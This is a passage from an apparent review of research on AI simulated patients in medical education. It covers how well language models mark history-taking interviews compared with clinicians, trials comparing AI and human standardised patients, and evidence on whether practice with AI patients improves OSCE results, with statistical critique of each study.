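The clinicians then settled on agreed marks, which Hirosawa and colleagues compared with marks from GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The ICC was 0.04 for GPT-5.2 and 0.22 for Gemini. Both models gave much lower marks than the clinicians, averaging 3.68 and 4.09 against 5.18. The gap was largest for management, where GPT-5.2 gave 2.93 and the clinicians 5.20.

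The clinicians and the models may have disagreed partly because they applied different standards. The clinicians knew they were judging junior doctors and may have asked whether each one would be safe under supervision. The models had only the wording of the marking scheme to go by, because the prompt included no examples of marked interviews. Gemini ranked the transcripts in a fairly similar order to the clinicians (a rank correlation of 0.62), so some of its disagreement was about how severely to mark. GPT-5.2's rank correlation was only 0.31.

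In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, an older model, ChatGPT-4, made the opposite error and gave higher marks than physicians for physical examination, patient notes, reasoning and management. A school that corrected for one model's leniency might therefore have to reverse the correction after an upgrade.

The examiners' disagreement makes their marks a poor standard for judging the models, but it does not show that the models were right. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also agreed poorly with each other (ICC 0.28). A better approach is to find out which mark was right when a model and an examiner differ. Some of the Peking Union researchers did this next in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using 240 transcripts from a final exam with SPs. A DeepSeek model marked 8,405 checklist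 items and gave the same mark as the examiner on 89.5% of them. Three experts re-marked the other 882 items without knowing which marks came from the model and which from the examiner.

The experts reached a majority view on 818 of these items, and it matched the model's mark on 65.5% of them and the examiner's on 27.9%. The examiners had mostly been too lenient. When the experts gave an item zero, the examiner had also given zero only 26.1% of the time, while the model had done so 69.3% of the time. An examiner who has to fill in 35 items while listening and watching can easily give credit for a question the student never asked.

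This is the best evidence that a model can improve on an examiner's marking, but the experts seem to have worked from the transcripts, as the model did, which may have favoured the model. Feng and colleagues say that a fairer test needs a reference that does not depend on transcripts. Two other models matched the experts on only about half of the disputed items. Correcting the disputed marks would also have moved 19.2% of students out of the grade band the model gave them, compared with 29.2% for the examiners' grade bands.

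Feng and colleagues propose using the model as a second marker, with experts reviewing only the items on which the two markers disagree. This would cut the experts' work by about 90% and miss few errors, since experts confirmed 99.1% of a sample of the marks on which the two agreed. The method would suit existing exams with human SPs, since it doesn't need an AI patient.

Other research suggests that examiners' disagreement depends on the task. *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, a review of 21 studies by Zhang, Daniels and colleagues, cites evidence that examiners' severity can account for up to 29% of the variation in OSCE marks. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* reports ICCs of 0.90 to 0.92 between people marking short written answers. These markers have a text in front of them and a clear idea of the right answer.

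### Checklist marking with AMTES

The closest agreement comes from systems that mark only whether the student covered a list of topics. One is the AI-Powered Medical History-Taking Training and Evaluation System (AMTES), which Liu and colleagues built at Shantou University Medical College. Thirty-one third-year students each completed three cases by typing. Teachers marked the 93 transcripts against 59 to 67 items per case, and the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) between their marks and those from AMTES were between 0.923 and 0.978.

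The team also marked the same transcripts with simpler versions of the system, which shows how much work lies behind these figures.

| Case | ICC with a minimal prompt | ICC with the detailed prompt | ICC with the detailed prompt and quotation checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.978 |
| Frequent urination | 0.414 | 0.663 | 0.923 |
| Abdominal pain | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.972 |

The detailed prompt included worked examples and split complicated items into parts. For instance, "persistent moderate-to-severe burning abdominal pain" became three items, for whether the pain burns, how bad it is and whether it is constant. The software also divided the list into four batches and marked them separately. For abdominal pain, most of the improvement came from these changes. For the cough, they made no difference, and all the improvement came from checking the quotations afterwards.

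The minimal version's marks were very stable but often wrong, so a teacher trying it out might not have noticed the errors. Liu and colleagues marked each transcript ten times and calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. For abdominal pain, it was 0.57% with the minimal prompt and 1.07% with the finished system.

When the team replaced DeepSeek-V2.5 with another Chinese model, Qwen-Max, and changed nothing else, the ICCs were 0.970, 0.893 and 0.973. Marking quality therefore seems to depend more on the prompt and checks than on the model, at least for these cases. But the team had spent two months refining the system on the same three cases, so marking a new case to the same standard might take similar work.

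Liu and colleagues also report that AMTES and the teachers agreed on more than 95% of items, with two or three differences per interview. Their printed formula appears to subtract the number of items one marker credited from the number the other credited. If so, opposite errors would cancel out, as they can in the Chengdu totals, and there would be more disagreements than reported.

The AMTES marks cover only the completeness of the history, so they leave out the half of the Peking Union mark on which agreement was worst. A follow-up, *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether they were still related to performance in a real exam. It compared 473 students' average practice marks with their marks at an OSCE station with an SP, where the examiners could not see the practice marks. The rank correlation was 0.388. Students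 whose practice marks were one standard deviation higher scored about 2.8 marks more in the OSCE.

The practice marks were about twice as strongly related to the history part of the OSCE mark as to the communication part (standardised coefficients of 0.391 and 0.189). Adding them to predictions based on two earlier exams in physical examination raised the share of variance explained from 14% to 24%. That is useful for spotting students who need help, but three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained. Some of that must be due to the OSCE itself, since each student did one station with one examiner. Able students probably do well in both the practice and the OSCE, so the correlation does not show that practice improved anyone's mark.

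### GPT-4's feedback in Tübingen

The kappa of 0.832 mentioned at the start comes from *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking* (Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier tests of checklist marking. In it, 106 students had eight minutes to type questions to a GPT-4 patient. GPT-4, given a second prompt, then marked whether each of 45 topics had come up, and one member of the research team did the same by hand.

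Agreement was poor on eight topics, with kappas below 0.6. For "current weight", GPT-4 gave credit in 79% of conversations and the human in 29%, because GPT-4 accepted any question about weight while the human required the actual figure. For "metabolism", GPT-4 gave no credit to a student who asked about diabetes and high cholesterol, although most clinicians would call these metabolic disorders. "Kidney" and "urination" overlapped in the case file, so the two markers put the same question under different topics. Hardly any students asked about blood disorders or rheumatism, and kappa was low for the reason shown in the invented example.

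Most of these problems are faults in the list, and a school could fix them by defining the topics more precisely. A more serious problem is that the prompt asked GPT-4 whether a topic had appeared in the conversation, not whether the student had asked about it. Under "infections", GPT-4 gave credit for the patient's remark about having many simple infections, but the human did not. The same fault gave a student credit for the hospital visit in Chengdu.

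A more recent study, *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini each agreed with a human marker with a kappa of 0.89 across 660 decisions about history-taking items. So automated checklist marking was already good in 2024 and has probably improved a little since.

### MedSimAI and the five-point scale

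MedSimAI, a practice platform developed by Cornell University and several American medical schools, marks communication as well as content. It uses the Master Interview Rating Scale, which has 28 items rated from 1 to 5. Hicke, Sewell and colleagues (2026, *MedSimAI*) compared its ratings with those that trained outside raters had already given to 104 OSCE transcripts, on the 19 items that applied. They used three measures from an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*).

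MedSimAI's rating matched the human's exactly 32.5% of the time and was within one point 64.1% of the time. Two ratings chosen at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. More than a third of MedSimAI's ratings were two or more points away from the human's, which on this scale can be the difference between a weak performance and a good one.

Hicke and colleagues emphasise how often both ratings fall on the same side of the line between 2 and 3, which separates poor performance from acceptable. This happened 87.0% of the time. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how many ratings were 3 or higher. If the human raters gave 3 or more on 87% of items, a program that always answered "acceptable" would agree with them just as often. The figure also appears to count individual items rather than students, so it does not mean that MedSimAI can identify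 87% of struggling students, although Hicke and colleagues interpret it in much that way. They recommend the marks for practice and say that human oversight is still necessary where exact marks matter.

### AI patients in a graded exam

At least one university, the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates, has used AI patients in an exam (Ahmad, Kavumpurath and colleagues, 2026, *Voices of Innovation*). Only 35% of students in its mental health nursing course could get a traditional psychiatric placement in 2023–24. The course first used ChatGPT's voice mode as a patient for practice, then built it into an OSCE.

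Each student received a randomly chosen case from a prepared set and had five minutes to read it. At one station, the student talked to the AI patient and tried to build rapport. At another, the student did a mental status examination, a structured assessment that covers mood, speech, thinking and insight. Between the two, an oral exam tested the student's knowledge of the case. Afterwards, the student had 30 minutes to write up the findings and a care plan.

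As far as the article shows, the marking did not depend on the AI. Ahmad and colleagues write that the communication station was marked with a structured rubric. They describe no automated marks and do not say who did the marking. Marking without the AI avoids the problems in the Peking Union study, since models and examiners agree least on the communication part of the mark.

The AI patient is the weaker part of this exam. Ahmad and colleagues have no evidence for their claim that using AI patients "eliminated variability" between performances, because they report that they did no reliability testing. The error counts from other systems suggest that two students with the same case would sometimes hear different facts. During practice sessions in hospitals, poor Wi-Fi interrupted conversations and background noise disrupted the speech recognition, and either problem would be serious in an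 exam.

The voice-only format also changes what the mental status examination tests, because ChatGPT is prompted to describe the patient's behaviour before each answer, for example "fidgets with hands". The student only has to interpret the fidgeting, but with an SP they would also have to notice it.

An older, scripted system was checked more fully before anyone relied on it. The review of 21 studies by Zhang and colleagues includes a 2011 Israeli study in which 262 students took both a conventional OSCE and one with computer patients. Their marks in the two exams correlated at about 0.7. Internal consistency, the degree to which an exam's items rank students in the same way, was 0.82 to 0.89 for the computer version and 0.65 to 0.74 for the conventional one. Sharjah could run a similar comparison by having one group of students take the same stations with an SP and with ChatGPT.

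## What happens when students interview both kinds of patient

The simplest way to compare an AI patient with a human one is to have the same students interview both, so that differences in ability cancel out. In a crossover trial, half the students meet the AI patient first and half meet the human first, so practice and tiredness affect both equally. The results so far conflict. In Japan, clinicians gave students higher marks when the patient was human. In a study of AIPatient, the system built on hospital records, students found the AI patient's emotions more believable than those of human volunteers. The two trials set up their interviews with human patients so differently that both results could be right.

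### Forty-eight students at Chiba

*Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient vs a Human Standardized Patient* (Yanagita, 2026) reports on 48 fifth-year students at Chiba University Hospital. Each student did two rounds of interviews, one by typing to GPT-4o and one with a physician playing the patient. Both rounds included a patient with depression and a patient with appendicitis. The order of the rounds was random, and they were at least three days apart. Two specialists in general medicine independently marked the students on selected items from the Mini-CEX.

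The students averaged 23.9 marks with the physician and 22.7 with the AI patient (P = .001). The gap of 1.24 marks is about 0.7 standard deviations, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.9 marks. The students did better with the physician on history taking and overall clinical competence. The two specialists agreed fairly well (ICC 0.76).

On seven-point scales, the students rated their satisfaction and rapport about the same with the AI patient (6.0 and 5.3) as with the physician (5.9 and 5.4). They thought they had engaged more actively in history taking with the AI patient (6.2 against 5.8, P = .009), although the specialists gave them lower marks for it.

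Students are marked on the Mini-CEX, and a patient who is easier to interview also raises their marks. The higher marks therefore don't prove that the physician played the patient better.

The students' rankings also seem to have differed considerably between the two conditions. If their totals in the two conditions were uncorrelated, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 marks (1.7 × √2). The published test statistic implies 2.3, which makes the correlation only about 0.07. The AI patient is not necessarily the cause, because two short interviews give an unreliable mark even with human SPs. But both conditions used the same two cases, so one would expect a good interviewer to do well in both.

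### Typing, feedback and the physician

The AI patient differed from the physician in several ways that have nothing to do with artificial intelligence, and typing is probably the most important. Forty ten-word questions take ten minutes to type at 40 words a minute, but less than three minutes to say. If time is limited, a student at a keyboard will ask fewer questions and get a lower mark for history taking, whatever the patient is like. But typing also lets the student reread the answers and take time over the next question. Yanagita suggests that the text format and the lack of nonverbal cues may have contributed to the gap.

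The physician, knowing which questions matter, may also have unintentionally encouraged struggling students with a look or a slightly fuller answer. Students may also try harder in front of a senior colleague. Most schools' SPs are not doctors, so the gap could be smaller with them.

The physician commented immediately after each interview, so students had advice on their first case before they started the second. With the AI patient, students got a physician's feedback only after both cases, which could have lowered their marks for the second AI interview. Comparing only the first interview in each round would remove this problem.

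The students also saw the same two cases in the second round, three days later, which was enough time to recover from tiredness but not to forget a diagnosis such as appendicitis. Half of the students started with each kind of patient, so remembering the cases should not favour either kind. It may have narrowed the gap between them, though, because a student who already knows the diagnosis can ask any patient the right questions.

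The specialists could almost certainly tell which interviews were with the AI. The team kept chat logs of those interviews and videos of the human ones, and the trial's abstract mentions neither blinding nor transcribing the videos. A specialist who expects typed interviews to be worse may mark them down. Good agreement between two specialists doesn't rule this out, because both could share that expectation.

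### The Dokkyo transcripts

An earlier Japanese trial did try to hide from the markers whether the patient was a human or a chatbot. In *Utility of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Japanese Medical Interview Training*, Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues (2025) had 20 junior doctors interview one patient with abdominal pain and then one with chest pain. Half typed to a customised ChatGPT for the first case and spoke to a human, played by Hirosawa, for the second. The other half did the reverse. The team transcribed the spoken interviews, removed the introductions, labelled every patient "Patient", and gave the transcripts to two physicians in random order.

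The doctors still scored higher with the human patient, averaging 5.47 out of 6 compared with 4.89 with the AI patient (P < .001). The physicians marking the transcripts may have guessed which ones were typed, as Hirosawa and colleagues concede, because people write differently from how they talk. But they could not hear or see the interviews, so the human's voice and face can't have raised the marks directly.

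In Hirosawa and colleagues' study, the gap between the AI and human patient conditions was 0.40 points for communication, among the smallest, and 0.70 for physical examination, management and the clarity of the transcript. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that the AI patient is weakest where human interaction matters, such as communication. The doctors did not physically examine a patient in either condition, so their physical examination mark depended on what they said they would check. Slow typing could explain the gap in that mark if the doctors ran out of time.

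The paper also describes clinical reasoning as comparable because the difference was not significant (4.75 with the AI patient and 5.30 with the human, P = .13), but this gap was larger than the one for communication. It also varied by case. For abdominal pain, the doctors scored 4.30 with the AI patient and 5.50 with the human, while for chest pain they scored 5.20 and 5.10. The abdominal case always came first, so the doctors who typed their interview for it were also new to the exercise.

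The marks are unreliable. The abstract gives lower figures than the table for the same comparisons. For communication, for example, the abstract has 4.48 and 4.95, while the table has 5.05 and 5.45. The same team's later study of automated marking seems to have used the same 40 transcripts, since its average mark of 5.18 is exactly halfway between 4.89 and 5.47. The two clinicians in that study barely agreed (ICC 0.14). Both read every transcript, so a harsh marker could not have created the gap, but marks this inconsistent are a weak basis for comparing six skills.

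### When the human has to type too

Yu and colleagues had everybody type, which removed the difference in channel. Twenty medical students each took two cases and interviewed both AIPatient and a human volunteer about each one. All interviews ran through the same web page, which did not show whether a person or a model was answering. The volunteers were trained but had no medical background. The paper gives their number as eight in one place and ten in another.

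The students rated both patients from 1 to 5 on 11 statements, and AIPatient had the higher average on all of them.

| Statement about | AIPatient | Human volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Believable emotions | 4.37 | 3.74 |
| No technical difficulties, such as delays | 4.39 | 3.79 |
| Improving the student's clinical reasoning | 4.41 | 3.97 |
| Answers matching the intended condition | 4.24 | 3.90 |
| Answers relevant to clinical questions | 4.27 | 4.23 |

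Only the first three differences were significant at the 5% level. Students also filled in a checklist of the information they had obtained, and in most areas they obtained as much or more from AIPatient.

The chat format makes the result for emotion less surprising. An SP shows pain or fear mainly through voice, face and posture, but the volunteers had to write these feelings down quickly while remembering a case. The Dallas transcripts suggest that language models readily put emotions into words. The study shows that a model can write a more emotional chat message than a volunteer, but not that it would seem more emotional than an SP in the room.

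The shared web page may not have hidden which patient was the model. Students praised AIPatient's rapid responses, and some complained that it wrote too much. A person has to read the question, think and type, so a long reply that arrives almost at once is a strong clue that a model wrote it. The volunteers' slowness may also have lowered their scores directly, because one of the statements on which scores differed significantly was about delays.

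Each student rated both kinds of patient, but Yu and colleagues used two-sample t-tests, which treat the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect, while counting several ratings from one student as independent makes it easier to detect one, so the net effect is unclear. The paper also gives the t value for emotion as 3.41 in the text and 3.02 in the table, though either would be significant.

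Twenty students with two cases each should have produced 40 ratings of each kind of patient, but several of the published averages are impossible with 40 whole-number ratings. All of them are possible with 41 ratings of AIPatient and 39 of the volunteers. Perhaps the team recorded one interview under the wrong kind of patient, which would hardly change the result but is another sign of loose reporting.

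Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies with 645 participants in *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education*. They rated the AIPatient trial as having a low risk of bias and counted it among the trials in which AI patients improved outcomes, in this case performance in history taking. But the students never took a test afterwards. Students can obtain more facts from one patient than from another because that patient is more forthcoming, which would be a fault in an SP.

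### Speaking to both at Yonsei

Voice interfaces let students speak to both kinds of patient instead of typing. *Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE* describes a system from Yonsei University in Seoul, where 60 senior students on an emergency medicine placement each did two 12-minute interviews. One was with an AI patient with acute pancreatitis, and the other was with a human SP portraying a patient with a ureteral stone, a kidney stone stuck on its way to the bladder. The AI patient ran on speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce sound without first turning the question into text, so they can, in principle, respond to how something is said.

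The design doesn't allow a fair comparison between the two patients, because their illnesses differed and students always interviewed the AI patient first. According to the study's *STROBE Statement*, a standard reporting checklist, the first 30 students got a cheaper speech model and the next 30 a stronger one. *Minimum items for the transparent reporting of clinical studies*, another checklist the team completed, identifies the models as OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini and gpt-realtime. The students' growing experience over the term, or any other change between the two halves of the study, could also have affected the comparison between the models.

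The study is more useful as a test of how well a spoken AI patient works. A researcher coded 3,282 exchanges, about 55 per student, for answers that missed the question, revealed too much, broke character or departed from the script. The cheaper model made these errors in 9.43% of exchanges, or about five per interview, and the stronger model in 1.77%, or about one per interview. Most of the difference came from answers that were irrelevant or revealed too much. Neither model departed from the script.

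The stronger model cost $0.78 per session and the weaker one $0.12. One emergency course paid its SPs €15 an hour, or €3 for 12 minutes, excluding training and waiting time. Saving 66 cents by choosing the weaker model therefore does not seem worthwhile.

Adding voice solved some problems but created others. Some students said the patient sounded too lively for someone in pain, and others said the pauses before its answers broke up the conversation. Several found it hard to show empathy to a patient they couldn't see. Students who had the stronger model gave higher ratings for feeling like a physician seeing a patient (4.27 out of 6, against 3.27).

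CPX-MATE also marked the students on a 45-item checklist. Its marks agreed closely with a professor's, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.916. AC1 resembles kappa but is less affected when nearly every mark is the same. The exception was whether the student had explored the patient's deeper concern, where AC1 was only 0.25. This matches the wider pattern that models mark facts better than communication.

### Compared with practice among fellow students

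Without an AI patient, a student revising at home would usually have to practise with a friend reading from a script. *Evaluating Perceptions of AI-Simulated Patients* (Poulose, Paulose and Bourne, 2026) surveyed 40 final-year students and newly qualified doctors in Britain who had used SimPat, a commercial platform whose cases are reviewed by clinicians. Thirty-four had typed to the AI patient and six had spoken to it. The paper reports ratings only for those who typed, who rated the AI patient 4.12 out of 5 for effectiveness and practice with peers or actors 2.71.

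Participants' comments explain the gap better than the scores do. They liked being able to practise at any hour without taking turns to play the patient, and one got through five or six cases in a sitting. Many also felt less embarrassed by mistakes, and one said that "the computer often knows more than friends". But they generally preferred peers for realism, because practising with another person involves eye contact, body language and empathy. One complained of "very long answers for simple no questions", and long answers also lengthen interviews in the Dallas study. For feedback, the AI patient scored only slightly higher than peer practice, at 3.41 against 3.21.

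The survey is weak evidence that the AI patient teaches better. The participants had chosen to use SimPat, and they rated practice with peers from memory. The question combined peers with actors, so the answers don't show what students thought of trained SPs. Nobody sat a test. Some of the researchers disclose an affiliation with the company that makes SimPat. The survey shows that convenience matters a great deal to students, and convenience may affect their ratings even when a questionnaire asks about something else.

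*AI-assisted virtual patient simulation and communication self-efficacy in healthcare professions students* (Merla, 2026) reports a study in which each student met only one kind of patient. During a 20-hour course at Foggia in Italy, 56 students of diagnostic health professions were randomly assigned to talk to a ChatGPT patient in voice mode or do role-play with human facilitators, with half in each group. A week later, the ChatGPT group was much more confident of its communication skills (a difference of 1.18 standard deviations), but equally anxious about communicating. Merla did not measure confidence before the course, so the groups may have differed from the start. Greater confidence also does not necessarily mean greater skill. At Chiba, students felt more engaged with the AI patient in the interviews that earned them lower marks.

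### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Channel | Who played the human | Outcome | Who rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yanagita | AI typed, human spoken | A physician | Mini-CEX total | Two specialists | Human higher |
| Yanagita | AI typed, human spoken | A physician | Satisfaction, rapport, engagement | Students | No difference, except engagement higher with AI |
| Hirosawa and colleagues | AI typed, human spoken | A researcher | Interview skills | Two physicians, from transcripts | Human higher |
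| Yu and colleagues | Both typed | Trained volunteers | Realism, ease, usefulness | Students | AI higher |
| *Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE* | Both spoken | An SP, with a different case | Errors in the AI patient's answers | A researcher | No comparison with the SP |
| Poulose and colleagues | AI typed, human spoken | Fellow students or actors, from memory | Effectiveness | Students and new doctors | AI higher |
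| Merla | Both spoken | Facilitators in role-play | Confidence | Students | AI higher |

Human patients did better than AI patients when clinicians marked the students, but AI patients usually did at least as well when students gave their opinions. Clinicians check whether students asked the questions they should have, while students' ratings also reflect how pleasant, quick and convenient the session was. The Chiba trial found both patterns in the same interviews, so the choice of rater alone can change the result.

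How well AI patients compare also depends on who plays the human patient. They did well against volunteers who had to type and friends who may not know the case, but less well against physicians who spoke freely. Students who rarely meet a good SP may also be easier to impress than the Peking Union students, who had just spent weeks practising with SPs and rated a spoken AI patient only 1.8 out of 5 for realism.

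None of these trials shows how much typing alone matters, because none randomly assigned students to type or speak to the same AI patient. Poulose and colleagues included users who typed and users who spoke, but only six spoke. Both Japanese trials used typed AI patients and found lower marks, which could reflect a large effect of typing or a real weakness in the AI patients. Comparing the seven rows of the table can't settle which explanation is right, because the studies differ in channel, human patient and outcome all at once.

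### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A school choosing between typed practice with GPT-4o and sessions with a physician can apply the Chiba result more or less directly, because typing is part of the option it is considering. A trial to test whether the model is a worse patient than a trained human would have to keep everything else the same.

Both kinds of patient could talk to the student by telephone. Doctors do hold consultations by phone, so this would put neither at an artificial disadvantage. A phone call leaves out body language, but so does most existing research. Zeng and colleagues found that none of the 23 studies they examined covered nonverbal behaviour or building a relationship with the patient.

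The language model and the human should work from the same case file, and the human should be a standardised patient with the usual training in that case. Each student should interview both kinds of patient, with a different case of similar difficulty for each, so that nobody meets the same illness twice. The researchers should randomise the order of the interviews and which case goes with which patient. Time limits should be the same, and feedback should come from the same source at the same point.

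Clinicians marking the interviews should not know whether the patient was a person or a language model. The Dokkyo study shows that this is difficult to hide, so the researchers should ask the markers to guess. If they guess right no more often than chance, the blinding worked. Replacing the patient's voice with an actor's in the recordings they hear would help, although it would be expensive. The analysis should compare each student's two marks directly, which the tests that Yu and colleagues used did not do.

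The trial would also need some students to interview two different human SPs, because human SPs vary too. A gap of 1.24 marks between the AI patient and the physician would mean little if two SPs playing the same case produced gaps just as large. Going by the spread of marks at Chiba, a crossover trial of 48 students has a good chance of detecting a difference of about one mark, but detecting half a mark would take about 170 students.

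To compare learning, researchers must also keep the amount of practice equal, or at least record it. *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* compared students who trained with AI patients to students who trained with SPs, and the AI group scored higher overall on communication skills afterwards. But the AI group had also completed more interviews in the same training time, and its advantage shrank once the researchers adjusted for this and for the students' starting level. The extra practice may still be a good reason to use an AI patient, since a school can't easily offer unlimited interviews with SPs, but it doesn't mean that students learn more from each interview.

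## Whether practice with AI patients improves clinical exam results

Students who practise with an AI patient tend to do slightly better in a later exam with a human SP than students in a comparison group, usually by two to seven marks out of 100. The meaning of this gap depends on what the comparison group did. In some studies, the comparison students had only their usual preparation. In others they practised with SPs or with each other, and in one they interviewed the same AI patients but got no AI feedback.

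### Sixteen extra cases in Montpellier

The largest randomised trial, *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance* (Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), assigned 247 students near the start of their clinical placements to 2.5 months with DocSimulator, an AI patient platform built on GPT-4, or to standard training. It ran at two sites from November 2023 to January 2024.

The platform offered 16 typed cases, and GPT-4 gave a score and written comments after each. *Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training* (Cheng, 2026), a summary written for clinicians, reports that teaching staff then marked students at two eight-minute clinical stations without knowing which group each student was in. The median mark was 11.4 out of 20 in the AI group and 10.7 in the control group (P = .02). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 1.2 marks, so the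 true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to just over a mark.

Every student also did a station on examining the ear with an otoscope, which typed conversations do not teach, and the two groups did equally well on it. If the AI group had been more capable or motivated, it would probably have done better there too, so this result makes it more likely that the practice caused the gap in the other stations.

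One student in the AI group missed the exam, compared with six in the control group. Better attendance may matter as much to a school as 0.7 of a mark, but with so few absences the difference could be partly due to chance. Students in the AI group reported feeling readier and less stressed, although only 72 of them and 81 controls answered that survey.

The trial shows the effect of adding AI practice to students' usual preparation. The AI group had up to 16 more cases than the control group and got comments on each, so the gain could come from the practice, the comments or both. Cheng points out that some controls may also have used AI tools on their own, which would have narrowed the gap. That problem has probably grown since 2024, because many students' usual preparation now includes a chatbot.

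### Human SPs at Duy Tan University

A school that already has SPs needs to know how AI patients compare with them. *Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students* (Dang, Luong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a third-year clinical skills course at Duy Tan University in Da Nang, Vietnam. None of the 67 students had formal training in history taking. In four-hour teaching sessions, 34 practised on laptops with AI patients from Geeky Medics, an educational platform, and 33 with trained SPs.

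Both groups improved on a ten-question multiple-choice test about the cases, from 3.4 to 8.6 in the AI group and from 3.2 to 8.0 in the SP group. At the end of the course, all students took the university's OSCE, which had one history-taking station. The examiners did not know which group each student was in. The AI group averaged 6.5 out of 10 and the SP group 6.3 (P = .54).

Dang and colleagues set out to show that the AI patients were better. When they found no significant difference, they ran a further analysis and concluded that the two methods were equivalent on the OSCE, meaning that the results differed by less than one point. This is a stronger claim than "no significant difference", which may only mean that a trial was too small to detect one.

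### Equivalent, or only no worse?

To show that a new method is non-inferior, researchers must show that it is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. To show equivalence, they must also show that it is not better by more than that margin. They do this by checking whether the confidence interval for the difference stays inside the limits.

Dang and colleagues adjusted the OSCE marks for the students' ages and for which class they were in. The adjusted difference, SP minus AI, was −0.475 with a standard error of 0.387, so the 95% confidence interval is

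−0.475 ± 1.96 × 0.387 = −1.23 to 0.28

This interval runs from 0.28 points in favour of students who practised with SPs to 1.23 points in favour of those who practised with the AI. The first figure is well inside the one-point margin, so the AI patients were non-inferior. The second is outside the margin, so the adjusted result does not show equivalence. The narrower 90% interval often used in equivalence tests also crosses the margin, reaching 1.11 points in favour of the AI group.

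The claim of equivalence probably rests on the unadjusted marks. On these, the AI group scored 0.2 points higher, and the published standard deviations imply an interval for the difference of about −0.6 to 1.0, which only just fits within the equivalence margin. Adjusting for age adds nearly 0.3 points to the AI group's lead, because the SP group was 1.7 years older on average and older students scored about 0.16 points higher in the OSCE per year of age.

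The trial was also smaller than it needed to be. The usual formula for the number of students in each group is

n = 2 × (2.576 + 1.645)² × SD² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, one point, and the two numbers in brackets reflect the strict standards of proof that Dang and colleagues chose. They assumed a standard deviation of 0.65, which gives 15 students per group. The actual standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.7, and using 1.6 instead gives about 91 per group.

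Even the evidence for non-inferiority is less secure than the interval suggests, because the researchers randomised four existing classes, not 67 individual students. A better teacher or livelier atmosphere in one class would raise its students' marks together. The statistical model allows for such differences between classes, but it can't estimate them well from only two classes in each group. In the strictest analysis, which treats the classes as the units, the multiplier used to calculate the interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30. The interval then runs from about −2.1 to 1.2, and the trial no longer shows non-inferiority.

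A one-point margin is also wide when marks vary as little as these did. In the Swedish study described below, two groups differed by 0.7 points on a ten-point exam, and 97% of one group passed compared with 80% of the other. Those groups could count as equivalent under the Vietnamese study's margin.

Finally, the trial had no control group that went without practice patients. The students took the OSCE at the end of a whole course, so their marks may have depended mostly on the rest of the teaching. If practice made little difference to either group, their marks would have been similar however good or bad the AI patient was.

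### Role-play in Hefei

At many schools, students routinely practise by taking turns playing the patient, without SPs or AI. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students*, compared this method with practice on a spoken AI patient at a hospital of Anhui Medical University in China. They randomly assigned 50 trainees, about ten months into residency, to the two methods. Both groups practised for one hour a week for eight weeks.

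In an exam with a standardised patient, the AI group averaged 84.31 out of 100 and the role-play group 80.56 (P = .04). The AI group scored higher for asking questions in a logical order (8.31 against 7.68 out of 10) but slightly lower for communication (7.80 against 7.94).

Both groups practised for the same number of hours, but the AI group got through about twice as many cases. Role-play takes up time with agreeing on parts, setting the scene and giving comments afterwards. The result therefore supports AI patients mainly as an efficient use of practice time.

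One examiner marked everyone and knew which group each trainee was in. The trainees also took an exam with the AI patient, which the software marked. The gap there was smaller, at 1.5 marks, and not significant (P = .12), even though the AI group would be expected to do especially well on a system it had used for eight weeks. The examiner's knowledge of the groups may explain part of the larger gap with the SP, but the two exams also differed in other ways.

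The paper gives the role-play group's standard deviation as 3.41 in two places and 7.41 in another. The larger figure fits the published test statistic much better. If 7.41 is correct, the role-play group's marks varied far more than the AI group's, and a few very weak trainees could account for much of the difference between the groups.

### Volunteers at Xiangya

Studies without randomisation are easier to run in a working school but harder to interpret. For example, at one medical school that used MedSimAI, the American practice platform, the average OSCE mark for history taking rose from 82.8 to 88.8, but an easier exam or a stronger year group could also have caused the rise. A pilot at a second school found no significant change.

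He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking*, tried to correct for such differences. At Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, third-year students could volunteer to practise on their phones with one new AI case a week for 11 weeks. All students had the normal teaching, including sessions with SPs. At the end of term, each student interviewed an SP about an illness not among the practice cases.

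The 120 volunteers who practised with AI patients had scored higher than the 48 other students on a test at the start of term. He and colleagues therefore used propensity score matching, which pairs students who seemed equally likely to volunteer based on their sex, subject, starting score and final exam case. In the 40 matched pairs, the AI group averaged 87.71 out of 100 and the others 83.74, a difference of 3.98 marks (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 7.40).

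Matching can only balance what the researchers measured, and the most useful measurement here, the starting test score, was a poor predictor of the final exam score. Among the matched students, ten extra marks on the starting test went with only about 0.1 extra marks in the final exam, so pairing students by starting score did little to ensure that they would otherwise have done equally well.

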